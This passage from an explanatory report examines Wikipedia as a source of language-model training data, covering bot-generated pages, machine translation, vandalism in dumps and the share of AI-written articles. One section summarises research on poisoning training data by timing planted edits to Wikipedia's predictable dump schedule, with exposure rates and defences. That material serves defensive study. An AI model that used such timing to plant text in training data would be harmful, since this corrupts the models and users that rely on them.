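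The experiments show that developers can drop over a quarter of the non-English pages with almost no loss in performance. They did not test decoders, the models behind chatbots, which write text one token at a time. Tatariya and colleagues tried to include one, DeepSeek, but it predicted the Wikipedia text well within the first few hundred training steps, a sign that it had already been trained on that text. Repetition could matter more for a decoder. A model that learned Cebuano mostly from Lsjbot's articles might write in Lsjbot's sentence patterns, which a test of sorting sentences by topic would not detect.

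### Filtering the South Slavic editions

Škorić and Palma also used MinHash on their seven South Slavic editions from April 2026. Their filter differs from the one in the audit because they wanted to remove articles that a program had probably generated from a database.

The method compares articles only with others in the same Wikipedia category, because generated pages in a series normally share one. It replaces digits with a placeholder, so two town pages with different populations can still match. It uses only the first 500 tokens of each article and excludes articles of more than 2,000 words, on the assumption that programs rarely write that much. Any pair with a similarity above 0.5 counts as a match.

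Each article's score is the average of its three highest similarities, with any missing values counted as zero. An article with one close copy at 0.9 scores 0.3, while a page from a long series scores close to 0.9. The program sorts the scores, finds the point where the curve bends most sharply, and deletes every article above it. Ordinary deduplication would keep one page from each group of copies, but this filter removes the whole series.

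| Edition | Articles before | Articles after | Articles lost | Words lost | Tier in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 528,932 | 224,439 | 58% | 62% | 3 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 221,523 | 121,985 | 45% | 15% | 3 |
| Bosnian | 76,426 | 46,472 | 39% | 18% | 2 |
| Macedonian | 112,888 | 93,274 | 17% | 9% | 2 |
| Slovenian | 137,994 | 119,566 | 13% | 3% | 1 |
| Croatian | 151,761 | 140,346 | 8% | 3% | 1 |
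| Bulgarian | 243,675 | 230,433 | 5% | 2% | 1 |

The two methods agree closely, although the researchers used different copies of Wikipedia and different rules. The editions that lost the most articles here are in the third tier of the audit, and those that lost the fewest are in the first.

Serbian is unusual because its deleted articles were long, averaging about 725 words, compared with about 600 for the articles that stayed. The deleted Serbo-Croatian articles averaged under 90. This may be partly because the conversion turns tables into running text, so a generated page with a large table of census figures becomes a long article. But the filter classifies an article by its opening, so if a program wrote the first paragraphs about a town and an editor later added its history, the filter would delete both.

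To check the filtering, Škorić and Palma compared how often the 100 most common words occur in the Serbian edition and in SrpKor2013, a general corpus of Serbian. The distance between the two, where 0 means identical frequencies, fell from 0.72 before filtering to 0.27 after. The filtered edition is much closer to ordinary written Serbian, at least in its most common words. They didn't run this comparison for the other six languages or train any models on the filtered text.

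### Machine translation by people who don't know the language

Bot-written sentences are repetitive, but someone who knows the language can check a pattern once and correct every article that uses it. Machine translation is harder to detect because each page contains different mistakes. Well-meaning contributors use Wikipedia's translation tools to fill editions in languages they can't read.

*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Jacob Judah, MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that volunteers who worked on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the Inuktitut edition and found that more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine-translated text.

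These figures are rough. The African ones are the impressions of people who repair the pages and may remember the bad ones best. The Inuktitut figure leaves out the shortest pages and counts a page with one machine-translated paragraph the same as a page that is entirely machine-translated. Still, the figures fit with earlier research that Tatariya and colleagues cite. One study found that the Yorùbá and Twi editions appeared to be written by non-native speakers and lacked necessary accent marks. Another found that speakers of Creole languages often could not understand sentences from the editions in their languages.

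Wikimedia's Language Committee decided to close the Greenlandic edition on 12 September 2025, judging that it could harm the language. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) records that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs, and later ones from tools such as Google Translate. The one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, spent time deleting such text. The committee moved what was left to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

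Closing the edition does not affect copies that developers already have. FineWiki's pages, for example, date from the month before the decision. English Wikipedia also receives text from language models, but it has thousands of active editors who can recognise bad English.

### Is there a feedback loop?

In Judah's "doom spiral," a translation program produces poor text in a small language, and people paste it into that language's Wikipedia. Developers then train the next program on that edition, so it learns the mistakes and makes more of them. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this loop than for others.

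Translation programs have produced bad text in small languages, and some of it has reached Wikipedia. The Greenlandic decision documents both, but nobody has measured the amount across all editions.

There is also good evidence that developers depend on these editions. Judah reports a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia supplied more than half of the training text for translation models in some African languages, including Yorùbá, Shona and Malagasy. He also cites German researchers who found in 2022 that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages. Newer systems may use more text, but companies rarely publish what they use for a particular language.

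The last part of the loop, in which faulty articles make the next translation program worse, has the least evidence. It is plausible because a model with little other text cannot detect mistakes, but no published experiment appears to have trained the same translation system with and without the machine-translated articles of a small edition. The closest evidence is the Belebele gains from filtering, but those filters removed repeated pages rather than bad translations.

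Machine-made text does not always do damage, and developers of translation systems often create some on purpose. In back-translation, a program translates genuine Yorùbá sentences into rough English, and the system then learns to turn the rough English back into the genuine Yorùbá. This works because the sentences it learns to write come from people, whereas a system trained on a bad Wikipedia article learns to write the faulty Yorùbá.

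The loop also depends on who edits. Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland with a few hundred speakers, has an edition of more than 6,000 articles. According to Judah, fluent speakers check them, and teachers ask for pages on subjects they need in class. This edition is much more useful than the Greenlandic one, even though Greenlandic has far more speakers, because people who know Inari Saami look after it. The audit puts both editions in its first tier, so a developer can't distinguish them by tier alone.

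### What language and script checks can catch

Hugging Face checks the language and script of the pages in FineWiki. A script check compares the letters on a page with the writing systems that the edition uses. It can find an English article in the Cherokee edition but not in the Yorùbá edition, because English and Yorùbá both use Latin letters. Finding one there requires a language identifier like those used in web pipelines.

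Language identifiers are least reliable for the languages that most need checking. Tatariya and colleagues avoided them because most identifiers that cover all of Wikipedia's languages were trained on Wikipedia. An identifier trained on bad Greenlandic text will label similar text as Greenlandic. When they tried one just to remove English pages, it also removed genuine text in Creoles and pidgins, including Nigerian Pidgin.

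FineWiki's language and alphabet checks don't detect repetition. Lsjbot's articles pass because they are in Cebuano and use the right alphabet, and FineWiki keeps 5.6 million Cebuano pages, about nine tenths of the edition. A developer who uses FineWiki for such languages should first run MinHash on it to find near-duplicate pages.

The most reliable way to identify machine-translated pages is to have a fluent speaker read them. If the speaker reads 100 randomly chosen pages and judges half of them machine-translated, the true share for the edition is probably between 40% and 60%. Most pages in small editions are only a few sentences long, so this would take a few hours per language.

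## Vandalism, planted text and AI-written articles in the copies

Thousands of people correct mistakes in the English edition, but a dump can preserve text that they later removed. If a vandal has just replaced a king's biography with an insult when the copying program reaches the page, the insult goes into the dump. An editor may delete it from the website three minutes later, but developers who use the dump will still train their models on it. Alex Lum, who has edited Wikipedia for more than 20 years, gave a similar warning about web scrapers in Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*.

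### How often a copy catches vandalism

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how long bad edits last on English Wikipedia. They searched edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for the comments editors typically leave when they undo someone's work, and assumed that the edit just before was the bad one. About half of the bad edits lasted less than five minutes, but 32% lasted more than an hour and about 10% more than a day. These figures leave out false statements that nobody has noticed.

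A dump made at a random moment catches little of the vandalism. Suppose, for illustration, that vandals damaged each of the 7.3 million English articles once a year and that the damage lasted three hours on average. About 2,500 articles, or 0.03%, would then be damaged at any time. Someone who knows when the dump will be made is much more likely to get a damaging edit into it.

### Planted text and a predictable schedule

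Data poisoning means planting material in a training set to change how a model behaves. In 2022 Wikimedia copied the English edition on fixed dates, in a regular order and at a steady pace, so an outsider could estimate when the copying program would reach a given article. A planted edit ends up in the copy if it is made before that moment and editors haven't undone it by then. The earlier the edit is made, the more time editors have to undo it.

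Carlini and colleagues combined their estimates of when articles were copied with figures on how long bad edits last, and concluded that 6.5% of English articles were exposed. This is far below the 32% of bad edits that lasted more than an hour because they could estimate each article's copying time only to within a range. They counted an edit only if it was made before the range began and survived until it ended.

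The 6.5% is the share of articles exposed, but nobody could realistically alter them all. That would mean editing about 470,000 articles in today's English edition, and Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks abusive accounts. Carlini and colleagues made no edits and knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset.

They were still concerned because earlier experiments had implanted specific errors in models by altering as little as 0.001% of the training set. Those models were trained on images, so the threshold may not carry over to language models. Wikipedia's small share of current training mixtures also reduces the danger. Wikis supply 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mixture, so all the exposed articles together would make up roughly 0.003% of it.

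Of the 35 other language editions that the researchers tested, 22 were more exposed than English. The median rate was 8.2%, with a range from 0.95% to 25.3%. Copying a small edition takes less time and varies less from one dump to the next, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied. Planted text would also make up a larger share of the training text in these languages.

Dumps are no longer the only target of planted text. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, said in September 2026 that chatbots had made slanted editing easier, because writing in Wikipedia's neutral tone used to take effort. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross added that chatbots pick up new edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets. A better copying schedule does not protect chatbots that read the live page.

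### Two defences

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikimedia makes its dumps. One is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a page will be copied. If the copying took 24 hours and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit, about 89.5% of articles would be safe (1 − 2.5/24). This is a little optimistic, because by the researchers' own figures 10% of bad edits last more than a day and another 22% more than an hour, which puts the average above 2.6 hours.

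The other defence would be for Wikimedia to hold the copy for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time before releasing it. The researchers estimate that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits undone from 50% to 90%.

Neither defence helps against an edit that nobody notices. Edits are most likely to go unnoticed in articles that few people watch, in editions with few editors, and when the planted statement is plausible.

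Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, and Carlini and colleagues sent them both proposals. The defence that the paper reports as adopted counters a different attack, on image collections that list web addresses instead of storing the pictures. Six of those collections now publish a digital fingerprint of each image, so a downloader can detect a swapped file. Fingerprints would not help with a Wikipedia dump, since they would only confirm that everyone had received the same planted text. Wikimedia's current monthly timetable can be just as predictable as the 2022 one.

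Dataset makers can apply the waiting defence themselves. They can use the full-history dump to choose a version of each article that stood for at least a day. A method that needs less computing is to compare two dumps made months apart and keep only the passages that appear in both, which removes short-lived vandalism along with anything new. For English and French, they can also use the revert-risk scores in Wikimedia Enterprise's structured files.

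### How much of English Wikipedia comes from chatbots

Vandalism usually disappears within hours, but chatbot text can look acceptable and stay for years. Estimates of how much chatbot text there is depend on whether researchers count new articles or all articles, and on how they identify it.

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, tested 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 with two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars. GPTZero is a commercial product whose method is secret. Binoculars measures how unlikely the text is according to one language model, then divides that by how unlikely a second model's predictions are according to the first. A low result suggests that a machine wrote the text.

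To control for false alarms, Brooks and colleagues ran both detectors on 2,965 articles from before March 2022, when few people used language models to write, and set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of them. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%, and subtracting the 1% gave an estimate of 4.36%. GPTZero had flagged 39 of the older articles, or 1.3%, so about 4% is closer. Brooks and colleagues treat the estimate as a lower bound because they could not measure how much machine-written text the detectors missed.

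Binoculars flagged 96 of the new articles, and 45 appeared on both lists. No older article did, so these 45 are very probably machine-written. The researchers read them and found that eight advertised a business, website or other organisation, and eight pushed a political view. One user had changed the stated result of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and then used AI to create a new article on the conflict. Wikipedia's volunteers later deleted the flagged pages and banned the user. Other articles came from people who seemed to know their subject, such as snakes or fungi, and used a chatbot to help them write.

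The share was much smaller across all articles, new and old. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared copies of English articles from 1 January of each year from 2018 to 2025. They had a model revise some of Wikipedia's best articles and noted which common words became more or less frequent. Models favour "crucial" and "additionally", for example. They then measured how far word use in real articles had shifted in the same way, after subtracting the trend from before 2023. They estimated an influence of about 1% in some subject areas, but the estimate depended on which words they chose. People may also pick up these words from chatbots without using one to write.

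Wiki Education, which brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, used the AI-text detector Pangram to check articles that its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, or 5.8%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026. None of the flagged articles predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the share among later articles was higher.

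Staff then read the flagged articles and compared them with their sources. Only 7% cited a source that did not exist, but more than two thirds cited a real source that did not contain the information. Most of these edits had seemed acceptable at first glance. Fluent sentences with unsupported facts are also a problem for training, because a filter based on style will keep them.

Text flagged as AI-generated in Wiki Education's student programme peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10% of the content students added, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Wiki Education attributes the drop to the warnings and training it began that autumn. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises, and staff remove what reaches live articles, so the 10% figure does not measure the share that ends up in a dump.

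The newest count is in *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), which covers October 2024 to September 2026 and includes every use of the template that editors place on English Wikipedia pages to mark them as AI-generated. It found 11,882 tags on 11,780 pages, about 0.16% of the edition. Editors added about 190 tags a month until November 2025 and about 920 a month after that. Three editors placed 70% of the tags that the researchers could trace to an editor, so the increase does not show that machine text grew fivefold. The researchers did not check whether the tags were correct.

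For comparison with the wider web, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of the AI-text detector Pangram on pages from Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. They found signs of AI writing in 10% of English pages collected in July 2026, and in more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, which gives a rough estimate of its false alarm rate.

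| Source | Text examined | Method | Share with signs of AI writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | New English Wikipedia articles, August 2024 | Two detectors | At least 4% |
| Huang and colleagues | English Wikipedia articles in selected subjects, to January 2025 | Word frequencies | About 1% in some subjects |
| Wiki Education | New articles by its participants since 2022 | Pangram | 5.8% |
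| Morgenstern and colleagues | English Wikipedia pages, to September 2026 | Editors' tags | 0.16% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages, July 2026 | Open version of Pangram | 10% |

### The English edition's rules

English Wikipedia's first general rule on machine-written articles was narrow. In December 2025, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models told editors not to use them to generate new articles from scratch, which left open what they could do with existing ones. On 20 March 2026 editors accepted a broader rule, after what 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes as months of heated debate. The rule forbids using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions, which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes:

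- Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some after checking them, provided the model adds no content of its own.
- Editors may use a model to translate articles from another language edition into English, if they follow separate guidance.

Wikipedia's guidance on LLM-assisted translation lets an editor keep the raw translation outside the live encyclopedia while working on it, but the editor must tag it at once for review by someone skilled in both languages. This requirement guards against the unchecked machine translation that has damaged some smaller editions, though it depends on finding enough reviewers.

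The ban was still in force in October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reported on it. It applies only to the English edition and is a guideline, so editors should generally follow it, but exceptions are allowed.

Jimmy Wales supports keeping AI from editing Wikipedia directly. On 22 June 2026 he said that newer models invent fewer facts but that the problem remains "very, very bad", according to TechCentral.ie's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026). But he saw a use for AI agents that alert editors to news they would otherwise miss.

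### How editors find machine text

Volunteers do most of the clean-up on the English edition, and some of them formed WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023. According to the Taiwanese news article *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), they start with suspicious phrases or formatting and then check whether each cited source supports the sentence. They also look at the page's first version and the contributor's other recent additions. In one case, an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French works on other subjects, and the French one was about a different organism.

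Volunteers can correct or delete AI-written text, talk to the person who added it, or take the case to a public noticeboard. Administrators can quickly delete pages with clear signs of machine generation, but a high score from a detector is not enough. According to Wikipedia's guideline, some people naturally write like a language model.

People who use language models heavily can tell whether an article is machine-written about 90% of the time, according to research cited in *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*. The share of their tags that are wrong depends on how many of the articles they check are machine-written. Suppose a reader who is right 90% of the time about both kinds of article checks 1,000 new articles, of which 50 are machine-written. The reader correctly tags 45 of those but also tags 95 of the 950 written by people, so about two thirds of the tags are wrong. If half of the articles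 are machine-written, only a tenth of the tags are wrong. Checking only pages that already look suspicious, and then reading their sources, makes the tags much more reliable.

The best detectors now raise few false alarms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from an earlier control period. On a benchmark of non-English text, it caught about 71% of the machine-written texts, while an open detector caught 36%. Wiki Education has no good way to measure what Pangram misses on Wikipedia and expects the task to get harder as tools for disguising machine text improve.

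Cleaning up machine-written text also takes far more work than generating it. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 flagged articles. They proposed some for deletion, and other editors reversed several of those proposals. Machine-written text also spreads within the encyclopedia. Some student drafts triggered the detector because the students had copied passages from existing articles.

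### Choosing a snapshot date

A dump from before November 2022 contains almost no chatbot text, but it lacks later events and corrections. A current dump includes them, along with some machine-written articles. The March 2026 ban does not clear machine-written text from later English dumps, since text added in earlier years stays until someone finds it.

A developer can combine revision history with an AI-text detector. Most articles in the English edition existed before ChatGPT's release, and a program can compare their old and new versions to find passages added since then. The developer can then run the detector only on those passages and on newer articles. This takes less computation than checking the whole edition and raises fewer false alarms, because it skips the older text. The detector may still miss machine-written text that a person has edited.

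Using editors' warning tags takes even less effort, but the developer has to check for them before converting the pages, because conversion normally deletes them. Dropping the tagged pages removes well under 1% of the edition, but it catches only what a small number of editors have found.

For general pretraining, how current a Wikipedia copy is probably matters more than how much machine-written text it contains. Bestvater and colleagues' figures suggest that a recent web crawl contains far more machine-written text than Wikipedia does, so a developer who combines a 2022 Wikipedia dump with a 2026 crawl gains little protection from such text.

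People who build tests from Wikipedia have a stronger reason to prefer older text. Huang and colleagues took a standard translation test based on Wikipedia sentences and replaced its reference translations with a chatbot's. On French, Facebook's NLLB model had scored 87.04 and a model from the Helsinki-NLP group 88.39. When the same models were scored against the chatbot's translations, NLLB got 96.75 and the Helsinki-NLP model 89.40.
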